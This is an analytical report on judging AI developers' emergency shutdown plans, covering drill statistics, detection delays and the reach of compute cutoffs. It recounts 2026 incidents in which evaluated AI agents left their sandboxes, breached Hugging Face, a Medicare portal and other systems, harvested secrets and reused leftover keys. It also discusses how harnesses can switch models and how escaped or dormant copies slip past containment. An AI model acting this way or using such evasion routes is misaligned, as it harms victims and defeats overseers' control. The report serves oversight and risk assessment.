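EPRI reasonably argues that a risk model is less accurate if it leaves out equipment that would help. But leaving the equipment out overstates the risk, while assuming an optimistic failure rate understates it. If a plant uses the lower estimate to justify relaxing another safeguard, the real risk could rise even as the estimate falls. This is a good reason to require stronger evidence for counting the equipment in the risk model than for buying it.

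An AI developer with a new compute cutoff also has little failure history. It may know how reliably its cloud provider carries out routine requests to stop a machine, but those requests don't come during an attack or cover every machine at once. Developers could pool their drill results, as the nuclear plants did with their tests. This would probably help less, because AI companies may have built completely different shutdown systems, while nuclear plants can buy the same pump.

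### What drills can prove

Drills can supply some of the missing history. If a shutdown has a failure on demand of p, and each drill is an independent trial, the chance of completing n drills without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

Any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The table shows how slowly the bound falls.

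| Drills without a failure | 95% upper bound on failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One successful drill shows that a shutdown is feasible but provides almost no evidence that it is reliable. Thirty clean drills support a claim that the shutdown fails no more than about 10% of the time. Supporting a limit of 1% takes 299 clean drills, or 473 drills with one failure. The company with the coding agent needed every link to work about 95% of the time, and supporting that figure for the shutdown command alone would take 59 clean drills.

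A command that has worked 30 times out of 30 may well fail much less often than the upper bound of 10%, so a developer could reasonably object if an assessor treated 10% as the expected failure rate. But short runs of success are weak evidence, since a command that fails 10% of the time would still pass ten drills in a row 35% of the time. If the decision depends on the shutdown being reliable, it makes sense to use the upper bound, or at least to report it beside the best estimate.

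The calculation also assumes that the drills are independent. An automated test could send the shutdown command 299 times in an afternoon, but every run would use the same password, network and software version. If the password expired the next day, the command would fail every time. For causes of failure that all the runs share, 299 tests may provide little more evidence than one. To make the drills more independent, a developer should vary the staff, the time of day, the system's workload and the part of the infrastructure that each drill covers.

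Some parts of the chain are harder to test in a drill than the shutdown command. A drill that begins with a staged alarm tests how staff respond, but not whether the monitor would have raised the alarm. A separate team could test detection by planting misbehaviour without warning the people on duty, although this only covers the kinds of misbehaviour the team thought of. To test whether a system stays stopped, the developer has to leave it off long enough to see whether other software restarts it, as some data-centre software does automatically when a program stops.

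A full shutdown may also be too disruptive to rehearse often. Nuclear plants have a similar problem. Operators can't safely turn some valves while the reactor is running, so they can only simulate that step, and the NRC expects plants to allow extra time for whatever the demonstration couldn't include. An AI developer could regularly shut down one part of its service and occasionally test the whole. The partial drills would be evidence that the shutdown command works on that part, but they wouldn't show that it works on everything at once.

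### When the model or infrastructure changes

Drill results apply to the system that the developer tested. The NRC wants repeat demonstrations of complex actions partly to confirm that changes to the plant haven't made those actions impossible. The one-plant evaluation had reached its ninth revision, which suggests that even a reactor's emergency plans need regular updates. AI developers replace models far more often than plants replace reactors. A developer that held one drill a week would need almost six years to complete 299 drills. A model that stayed in service for four months would go through about 17, enough for an upper bound of 16% on the failure rate.

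A change to the system doesn't necessarily invalidate every earlier test result. A new model may work faster, start more processes or misbehave in ways the monitor has not encountered, so earlier results about detection and timing may no longer hold, but results for a physical power switch would mostly still apply. After a move to a different cloud provider, the monitor could work as before while the shutdown command no longer has permission to stop the new machines.

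The choice of which drills to count can matter more than the results of the latest ones. Suppose a developer has completed 60 clean drills on its old infrastructure and 10 since moving to new infrastructure. Counting all 70 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 4%, while counting only the recent 10 gives 26%. The right figure depends on whether the move changed anything the shutdown relies on. The developer should specify in advance which changes restart the count, so that it cannot choose the more flattering figure afterwards. Each drill record would also need to identify the model, infrastructure and staff involved.

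### What developers publish

Very little evidence of this kind is public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies' measures against loss of control, where an AI system escapes human direction, were "vastly underdeveloped". Companies typically described open research questions instead of measures. The review concluded that companies might be unable to show they were ready to contain emerging risks.

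The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, looked for plans to control models inside AI companies. Its *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) reports that it found no public control plan from Anthropic or OpenAI, though both had made related commitments. Anthropic said that once AI could fully automate the work of its junior researchers, it would write a case explaining how it had reduced the risks from models with misaligned goals. OpenAI said it would require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. These are promises to have safeguards when models reach certain abilities, and neither describes how staff would stop a model that was already misbehaving.

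In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, graded the containment plans of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Guidelight graded the plans against six priority practices from its own standard and considered only public material. The practices included logging and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending them after a rise in flagged behaviour, and getting independent checks and publishing the results.

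Guidelight also looked for a containment plan, which Inc. Russia reports it defines as a protocol, prepared in advance, that takes effect when a company detects a model trying to get around human control. The plan should specify which permissions the company would revoke, who could continue working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the model down completely. This covers some of what the nuclear criteria would require of a written procedure, but a company could publish such a plan without having tested it.

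OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5. Assodigitale attributes this to OpenAI's record of suspending or stopping work, including internal development and training, several times after security incidents and describing the steps it had to take before restarting. But Guidelight found no formal public plan for future misalignment incidents. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, with Google and xAI in between. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight noted that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report doesn't mention restricting a model's deployment. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, said he was struck by how little companies disclose about what they would do in a serious incident.

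A low score doesn't show that a company has no plan, since Guidelight didn't assess private documents. Google said the grading didn't reflect all of its safety measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing AI risks. An assessor with access to internal documents could reach a different conclusion about any of the five companies. Without that access, an assessor has no basis for crediting a plan that may not exist.

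OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has a process for restricting a model's permissions, suspending its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline, and that it has used this process. Real use is better evidence than an untested document that OpenAI can stop its own systems. To judge reliability, an assessor would need to know how many times staff had tried, in what circumstances, how long each attempt took and whether any had failed. Halting a training run after an incident is easier than stopping agents in the middle of an attack, so success at halting a run wouldn't justify the same credit for stopping an attack.

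Companies may also have legal reasons to say little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, said that a company that makes very specific public commitments and fails to keep them could face false advertising claims. New disclosure laws in California and New York may limit how much companies can withhold. Li's concern applies mainly to promises about future conduct, so a company could publish the number of drills it has held, the conditions, the times and the failures without promising how the next shutdown will go. If those details would help an attacker, it could show them to an independent reviewer and publish only the reviewer's findings.

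## Whether detection and shutdown come before the harm

An AI system may misbehave for an hour or for three months before an alarm sounds, however well staff have rehearsed a shutdown. Several incidents in 2026 have dated records, and in most of them the developer took far longer to notice the problem than to act on it.

### What the time required consists of

The time required has five parts:

- Detection lasts from the first dangerous action until a person or program notices that something is wrong.
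- Attribution means finding out which AI system is responsible and where it is running.
- Decision lasts until someone with the authority to stop the system orders a shutdown.
- Execution lasts from the order until the system's processes end.
- Confirmation means checking that nothing is still running, and repeating the command if something is.

A shutdown comes in time if the five steps together take less than the time available. An assessor should include the time spent on confirmation, even though it doesn't delay a shutdown that worked at the first attempt, because if one copy of the model kept running, nobody will know until they check.

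Suppose the company with the coding agent needs 72 hours to notice a problem, two hours to trace it, an hour to decide, one minute to run the command and half an hour to check the result. The total is about 75.5 hours, or 76.5 if the command takes an hour. Neither response would count as reducing the risk of a harm that becomes irreversible within a day. If the harm grows evenly over ten days, the one-minute command would prevent 69% of the damage and the one-hour command 68%. Cutting detection from 72 hours to one would prevent 98%.

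These figures treat detection time as fixed, but it varies, and an average can mislead in either direction. If staff notice half of all incidents within an hour and the other half after ten days, the average is about five days. Judged by that average, staff would notice too late to prevent a harm that takes a day, but they would notice half the incidents in time. An average calculated from past incidents also leaves out those that nobody noticed, so it can make detection look faster than it is. An assessor needs the share of all incidents in which the five parts together take less than the time available.

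### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack ended on 13 July, but OpenAI didn't begin stopping its evaluation runs until 19 July. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives UTC times for most of the main events.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that some agents had reached the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. As Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. After an outage, responders found on 5 July that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made changes and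 resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but agents were on the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July.

Detection and attribution both worked in June, but nobody decided to give the shutdown command, so a faster command would have made no difference. *Fortune*'s "OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face should be ringing alarm bells" (2026) asks why OpenAI didn't halt the evaluation and pause training once it knew about the message board. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board at the time. Stopping the June run might still not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI interrupted the agents' access on 5 July, but they were back on the internet soon after the evaluations resumed.

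The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems at 04:38 on 11 July. By 00:50 on 13 July they had downloaded some of its private source code. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline that skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. This is the best available time for the end of the attack, though the reconstruction includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems.

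It is less clear when Hugging Face first noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face...*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests a later date. If the disclosure is right, Hugging Face took much less than two days to end the attack.

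An alarm at 12:03 on 19 July started OpenAI's response, and staff began stopping the active evaluation runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets stored on OpenAI's systems and took control of a machine outside their test environment. They solved their evaluation task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began.

The alarm concerned agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes this activity as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days. If the agents had not set off the alarm that day, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover what they had done elsewhere.

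Confirming that the shutdown was complete took longer still. OpenAI had blocked new runs of the evaluation by 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down one more saved version that it had since identified. The response time was less than six hours if measured from the alarm to the first command, but ten days if measured to the shutdown of the last known version.

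OpenAI had about 76 hours to prevent the breach altogether, from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July until they obtained data from Hugging Face. The alarm came about 276 hours after the agents' return, and OpenAI began stopping the runs at about 281 hours. Even a shutdown completed one minute after the alarm would have been about 200 hours too late to prevent the breach.

Outside reviewers have checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the incident at OpenAI's request, but *Fortune's OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face (2026)* reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. The times for OpenAI's shutdown on 19 July therefore come only from OpenAI. They aren't especially flattering, which makes them more believable, but an assessor deciding how much credit to give the response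 would want them independently checked.

### Attribution across two companies

During the attack, Hugging Face could see the damage but couldn't shut down the model. OpenAI could have, but it hadn't noticed the damage. In its disclosure, Hugging Face wrote that it didn't know which model had powered the agents. It considered both a commercial model with its safeguards defeated and an unrestricted model that anyone could download. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

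OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Making this connection matters for warning victims, but a shutdown needn't wait for it. OpenAI had begun stopping the runs the day before, when it knew only that its agents were misbehaving on its own systems.

Safeguards on other AI models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their filters blocked its requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours, though such work would usually take days. A response plan that relies on AI for analysis should therefore name a model that will process the evidence, and staff should test it before an emergency.

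### Incidents found in old records

OpenAI at least had an alarm, whereas Anthropic found its own incidents by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

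Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, but the earliest incidents dated to April and had gone undetected for at least 12 weeks. By the next day, it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and identified the three incidents. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. The two victims it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything either.

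The delay was similar in Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from documents released to the Australian parliament. The agent got in at around 4 to 5 a.m. Australian eastern time on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and left a small test file on the server, but that there was no evidence it had read patient records or kept its access.

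OpenAI waited another 29 days before it emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity authorities learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but *Cyprus Mail's OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal (2026)* reports that he also wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

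### A one-hour response

OpenAI describes a much faster response during an evaluation of one of its models at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI. The model used real external accounts and services outside the limits of the test. On 28 July, UK AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within roughly an hour of detecting it.

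This is good evidence that an organisation with working monitors and staff ready to act can complete the later stages in about an hour. But that hour starts at detection, and the total time cannot be calculated without knowing when the model took its first unauthorised action.

OpenAI stopped a training run after an incident on 20 September 2026. The time between the first unauthorised action and the stop isn't established, so the case can't be cited as another example of a fast response.

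| Case | First unauthorised action | Noticed by developer or tester | Delay before noticing | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, after the July restart | 8 July | 19 July | 11.5 days | 5.5 hours to begin |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April | 23 July | At least 12 weeks | Same day |
| Medicare portal | 18 June (UTC) | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | Nothing left to stop |
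| UK AISI evaluation | Unknown | 28 July | Unknown | About an hour |

In the cases where both delays are known, detection took many times longer than shutdown. If the company with the coding agent has money for only one improvement, these cases suggest spending it on detection, although in June OpenAI had an alarm and didn't act on it.

### Fast harms, slow harms and harms already in motion

The Medicare agent completed its actions within about an hour. A team that responds as fast as UK AISI's would have had to notice the activity almost immediately to prevent any of it.

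The Hugging Face breach was slower. About 44 hours passed between the agents' first success there and their download of the source code. If OpenAI had noticed within a few hours and stopped every agent involved an hour later, it would have prevented the download of the code but not the first loss of data. A risk case should therefore count the breach as several harms with different deadlines, and claim credit only for those the shutdown would come early enough to prevent.

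Some harm continues after the system that caused it has stopped. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model obtained the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Shutting the model down right after it published the package would have prevented it from using the credentials, but the package would still have been available to download.

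Stolen credentials are a similar problem because they keep working until their owner replaces them. During the OpenAI incident, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them on 19 July to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents wouldn't have prevented this unless someone had also cancelled the keys.

Once harm is under way, how soon victims are told matters as well as how soon the shutdown happens. Anthropic told its victims four days after it stopped its evaluations. Before OpenAI contacted it, Hugging Face had limited the damage by replacing two of its stolen credentials. In Australia, the agency did not know about the weakness in the portal for almost three months, during which anyone else who found it could have used it.

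An assessor can account for this by dividing the expected harm into the part done before the shutdown, the part the shutdown prevents and the part that continues regardless. If a shutdown works, the unmitigated fraction is the first part plus the third. Suppose 30% of the harm from the coding agent is done before the shutdown and another 20% would continue regardless. Even a perfect shutdown could then prevent only half the harm. With the 41% chance of success assumed earlier for the whole chain, the shutdown plan would reduce the expected harm by about 20%, and the company's risk would fall from 10 in 1,000 to the equivalent of about 8.

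Cancelling credentials, withdrawing published files and warning victims can reduce the harm that continues after a shutdown. These emergency measures are separate from the shutdown and take different amounts of time, so a developer that wants credit for them has to show how quickly it can carry out each one.

### How far the incidents apply to a future emergency

A developer could object that these were tests, and that it watches its commercial products more closely. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI had switched off its deployment safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later ran its products' automatic reviewer on a set of records from the incident, and reports that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic similarly says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did.

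Both companies made these judgements after the event, when they knew what to look for. The alert of 27 June also showed that flagging a problem does not in itself shut a model down. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the usual ChatGPT setup. This supports a lower estimate of the probability of such behaviour, but it is irrelevant to how quickly staff would respond if the model misbehaved anyway.

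The objection is weaker for AI systems that a developer uses internally. The agent in the Medicare case was an internal agent that lacked the safeguards of public models, and its task was to research medical spending, not to practise hacking. Anyone assessing the risk from a rogue internal deployment, in which agents run on the developer's computers without its knowledge or permission, should therefore take the slow detection in these cases seriously. Detection could be even slower if the agents tried to hide.

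The harm in these incidents was limited, but emergency shutdown did little to limit it. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to attempts to solve evaluation tasks, and Anthropic found no sign that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The worst effect Anthropic identified was access to a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Agents trying to cause damage, with the same access for the same length of time, could have done much more before anyone stopped them.

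Detection may well be faster now. After an attack that spread over a weekend, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is adding monitoring of its models' written reasoning, along with rules for which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause an activity. Anthropic is expanding its continuous monitoring of evaluation records. These changes address failures that the incidents exposed, and the old delays shouldn't count against the companies forever. But until the companies have measured the new delays, a claim of detection within minutes is a design target.

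The published cases aren't a random sample either. An incident that staff stop in its first minute may never become public, so the known cases may be worse than the typical incident. Incidents that nobody has found are also missing, and including them would make the record look worse. A developer's complete incident log could correct the first bias, and searches of old records, like the ones that uncovered the Anthropic and Medicare cases, could reduce the second.

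### The timing record an assessor should demand

An assessor should ask for the same timestamps, in one time zone, from every incident, near miss and realistic drill:

- the first dangerous action, even if staff discovered it only later
- the first alert, and when a person first read it
- when staff identified the system responsible
- the decision to stop it or let it continue, and who made that decision
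- the shutdown command, and the end of the last process
- when the last stolen credential stopped working, and when the victims learned of the incident

The record should include alerts that staff dismissed. A list of only OpenAI's completed shutdowns would omit the events of 27 June, which are more informative about its decisions than any later shutdown. The record should also distinguish the start of a shutdown from its end. Responders "began stopping" the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, and an assessor who treated that time as the end would underestimate how long a shutdown takes.

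The developer should also estimate the time available to prevent each harm it wants credit for preventing, and explain the estimate. The time available should exceed the response time by a margin, as in the nuclear criteria. An independent reviewer should be able to check the timestamps for both the attack and the response against the original logs.

Most developers will have too few real incidents to estimate how long detection takes, so they will need planted ones too. Suppose the company with the coding agent plants 20 incidents, and in 12 of them the staff complete the shutdown within six hours of the first dangerous action. This suggests roughly a 60% chance of stopping similar behaviour before it causes a harm that takes longer than six hours. For a harm that takes one hour, the company would have to count only the shutdowns completed within an hour. If there were none, the plan would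 deserve no credit against that harm.

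## Whether a cutoff reaches every running copy

A shutdown completed within an hour prevents harm only from the copies it stops. Reach is the share of running copies and connected processes that a measure can stop. It largely determines the third link in the shutdown chain, the chance that all copies stop once someone gives the order. The example of the company with the coding agent put that chance at 0.9. Whether that is reasonable depends on which computers run the model and who controls them.

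### Where a frontier model runs

To use a trained model, an operator loads its weights onto chips and runs an inference service, software that takes in requests and returns the model's answers. An agent also needs a harness, software that gives the model its instructions, keeps a record of what has happened and carries out the actions the model chooses. The harness can run on a different computer from the model and may belong to a different company.

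| Where it runs | Who can cut it off | How | What can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own clusters | The developer | Cancel credentials, stop the inference service, isolate the network, cut the power | Saved weights, and programs the agent started on other machines |
| Rented cloud | The developer and the cloud provider | The same steps, or suspend the cloud account; only the provider controls the power | Copies with other providers, and backups |
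| Customers' agent software | The customer; the developer can only cut its access to the model | End the program, cancel its credentials, or suspend the customer's account | Software that switches to another model |
| Copied or openly released weights | Whoever controls each machine | Cut the account, network or power at each location | Every copy that nobody has found |

These measures differ in what they stop, even on a single cluster. Cancelling an agent's credentials limits what it can do but leaves the model running. Stopping the inference service cuts off every agent that relies on it, including agents that staff didn't know about. But a rogue internal deployment might have loaded its own copy of the weights elsewhere on the cluster, and that copy would keep running without the service. Ordinary programs that an agent had written and started would also keep running, since they don't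 need the model. Cutting the power would stop all of these if they were in the same building.

Controls built into the chips could in principle reach further, because they would travel with the hardware. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) assess what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They rated data-centre controls, such as kill switches for the centre's chips, "high" for readiness, meaning that no technological hurdles remain. They rated controls inside the chips "low", meaning that even functional prototypes don't exist. They call their ratings preliminary, and the technology may have advanced since July 2025. Either way, a developer can claim credit in a risk case only for controls it can show are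 fitted to the chips its model runs on.

### A model confined to one data centre

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that an AI "kill switch" could be "trivially easy" at the level of a building or data centre. Someone could pull a plug, cut the power or block internet access. Barnett and colleagues also consider this kind of shutdown technically relatively simple.

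*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Class 0, the mildest, covers targeted measures affecting up to a single facility, such as shutting down one data centre. A developer can typically take these without outside help. The paper recommends preparing automatic kill switches at this level for accidents, and designing them to disconnect the system if the switch breaks or someone tampers with it.

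A physical power switch that the agent can't affect might raise the third link's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.99. The whole chain's chance of success would then rise only from 41% to 45%, because detection is still the link most likely to fail.

The developer also has to show that the model is confined to one building. It would need a register of every copy of the weights, including backups and test versions, and network records that would reveal a large transfer. OpenAI identified one saved version late in its response to the Hugging Face breach, which shows how easily a developer can miss a copy.

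A cutoff that reaches every running copy still doesn't remove what those copies have already sent out. Before staff at UK AISI stopped their evaluations in July, the agent being evaluated had submitted a malicious code change to a real public software project, and stopping the evaluations couldn't withdraw it.

### A model served through several clouds

Cutting power to one building would not stop a large commercial model. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. Those that still had power would keep answering requests, and the service might automatically send the affected customers to them.

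Suppose the company with the coding agent rents computers from three cloud providers and must ask each one separately to stop the model. If each request works 90% of the time and the failures are independent, all three work 73% of the time (0.9³). This lowers the chain's chance of success from 41% to 33%. The 33% figure is cautious because stopping two of the three providers would still prevent some harm, but a single surviving copy may be enough to finish an attack.

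A full shutdown also takes as long as the slowest provider needs to stop the model. If two providers stop it in 20 minutes and the third takes six hours, the shutdown takes six hours.

A developer can do better if it has one command that stops its inference service at all three providers. If that command works 90% of the time and staff can fall back on calling each provider, the chance of stopping the service everywhere is about 97%, assuming the two methods fail independently and there is time to try both. They wouldn't be independent if losing one login system both disabled the command and prevented staff from proving their identity to the providers.

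*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists shutting down specific computing clusters or cloud regions as a Class 1 measure, along with broader network disruption and disabling autonomous robots. It predicts an abrupt jump from Class 0 to Class 1. The paper considers it unlikely that an incident would require restrictions on only two or three data centres, because anything too large for one would probably involve many coordinating agents or widely distributed copies. That may be right for a system that has already spread by itself, but the developer of a commercial model served through three clouds chose the locations and can list them in advance. This case falls between shutting down a single data centre and hunting for unknown copies, and a well-prepared developer can earn substantial credit in it.

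The paper also warns that Class 1 measures assume the AI system depends on infrastructure that the authorities can access and control. For a commercial service, a developer can partly test this assumption by stopping the model at every listed location and checking whether any copy still responds. The test does not show whether a government could legally compel a provider to take part.

### Agents that can switch models

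In the same USA Today article, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, raises an objection to kill switches. He compares an AI agent to a play in which the model is the actor and the harness is the stage and script. An understudy can replace the actor, and a harness that loses its connection to OpenAI could likewise switch to Anthropic, then to another company's model, and finally to a Chinese one. Nguyen adds that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can exist anywhere on the internet. He concludes that the only guaranteed kill switch is to shut down the whole internet.

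Nguyen's objection doesn't contradict Vermeer's remark, because Vermeer describes stopping whatever runs in one place, while Nguyen describes stopping a task that can move elsewhere. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop every copy of the model inside it, but a harness on a customer's laptop could continue the task by sending its next request to a different company.

A developer that claims credit for a cutoff should specify which harm its risk case covers. If it covers only harm from the developer's own model, the cutoff may deserve full credit even if the agent continues the attack with another model. If it covers all harm to the people the agent is attacking, the developer should count the part of the attack that the next model completes in the unmitigated fraction.

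Nguyen's argument doesn't fully support his conclusion about the internet. The harness needs an account with each company whose model it uses, and each company can suspend that account. A replacement model may refuse the task or be less capable of completing it. The owner of the computer can also end the program. His argument better supports his claim about guarantees, since a harness that can use an openly released model on its own machine can continue without any company's permission.

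He also argues that a model without a harness can't be rogue, by definition. But OpenAI treated the model as part of the problem in July, when it stopped all use of the model mainly responsible for the breach and of models derived from it. Dangerous behaviour could return in a new harness if it comes from training, or with a new model if it comes from instructions stored in the harness. Staff responding to an incident may not know the source, so stopping both the model and the harness is safer.

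The organisation that runs the harness is best placed to stop it. On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. DIGIT reports that the advice is mainly for organisations that build the environments in which agents run. The NCSC advises them to maintain an emergency shutdown capability so that they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) describes the recommendation as keeping the ability to shut agents down immediately.

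The NCSC also recommends sandboxing agents, or confining them to restricted environments, which limits the number of places a shutdown has to cover. It advises logging agents' activity and making each action attributable to a particular system or user. Without that, staff who see a suspicious action may not know which agent to stop. Earlier NCSC guidance, as reported in CyberMaterial's *NCSC releases agentic AI security*, recommended temporary credentials that an organisation can revoke once a task is complete. If those credentials also expire automatically, an overlooked agent will eventually lose its access.

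The government agency's advice to have an off switch is sensible, though formal guidance will eventually replace it. The advice isn't evidence that any particular organisation can stop its agents. A developer with thousands of business customers can't count their off switches as risk reduction merely because the agency told them to have one. It would need to know how many customers have a working switch, or build one into the harness it supplies.

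### Weights outside the developer's control

Once weights have left through open release, theft or self-exfiltration, the developer's own compute cutoff deserves no credit for reducing harm from the outside copies. Others might still be able to stop them. A cloud provider, for example, can suspend the account running a stolen copy, but only after finding it. Barnett and colleagues describe an optimistic case in which a rogue AI has spread to a few data centres that are easy to locate and shut off. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines. They think tracking down those copies could be "effectively impossible", and that it is unclear whether any technically feasible shutdown exists. They suggest further research on measures including shutting down parts of the electrical grid.

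The table continues the coding-agent example, with a starting risk of 10 in 1,000. It assumes that a successful shutdown comes before any harm, and that the company still uses three clouds in the last two rows.

| Situation | Harm within the cutoff's reach | Reduction in risk | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | All | 41% | 5.9 in 1,000 |
| Three clouds, each stopped separately | All | 33% | 6.7 in 1,000 |
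| Weights copied; half the harm comes from outside copies | Half | 17% | 8.3 in 1,000 |
| Weights copied; all the harm comes from outside copies | None | 0% | 10 in 1,000 |

If the weights escaped, the starting risk would probably not stay at 10 in 1,000, because the developer would also lose its filters and monitoring on the escaped copies. An assessor would need to estimate the probability of an escape and make a new estimate of the whole risk if one happened.

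The share of copies stopped can also be a misleading measure of the share of harm prevented. Suppose a cutoff stops 990 of 1,000 copies. If the harm depends on total computing, as when copies send out fraudulent messages in bulk, the cutoff may prevent about 99% of it. But if one surviving copy holds the passwords to a hospital's systems, the cutoff may prevent none of the harm. The surviving copies may also multiply. If the ten doubled in number every day, there would be 1,000 again in about a week.

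Hardware could limit how well escaped copies work. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes a rogue AI that restarts from weights scattered across consumer devices, but acknowledges that the computation and delays might be excessive. A developer could reasonably argue that such a copy would do less harm per day than one in a data centre, but would have to support this with tests on similar hardware. The argument lowers the expected harm from outside copies but doesn't extend the cutoff's reach.

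Copies that aren't running are a further problem. The paper distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from operating freely, from "threat neutralization", which removes the system before anyone lifts the containment. If a cloud region comes back online with a dormant copy still on its disks, the danger may return almost in full, and the shutdown chain fails at its fourth link. The paper suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" and keeping them in it until staff have checked them.

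Most of the options for limiting outside copies have to be in place before the weights leave. Barnett and colleagues rated security for model weights "medium" for readiness and limits on open release "high". They gave a "low" rating to models that run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights hard to use elsewhere. Stricter identity checks by cloud companies and online financial services could make it harder for a rogue AI to acquire new machines. Most of these safeguards are always on. A developer can claim credit for them because they make escape less likely or slow the spread, but they don't show that the developer could stop a copy that had already escaped.

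### RAND's options for a worldwide shutdown

If copies had spread around the world, a government might consider measures that don't require finding each one. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his doubts about global options don't contradict the claim that a local cutoff is trivially easy.

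One option is to detonate nuclear warheads in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer calculates that roughly 150 detonations would expose 10% of the Earth's land to a strong enough pulse, if each covered 100,000 square kilometres. Even then, the walls of large computing facilities might protect the machines inside. Other countries could also mistake the detonations for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

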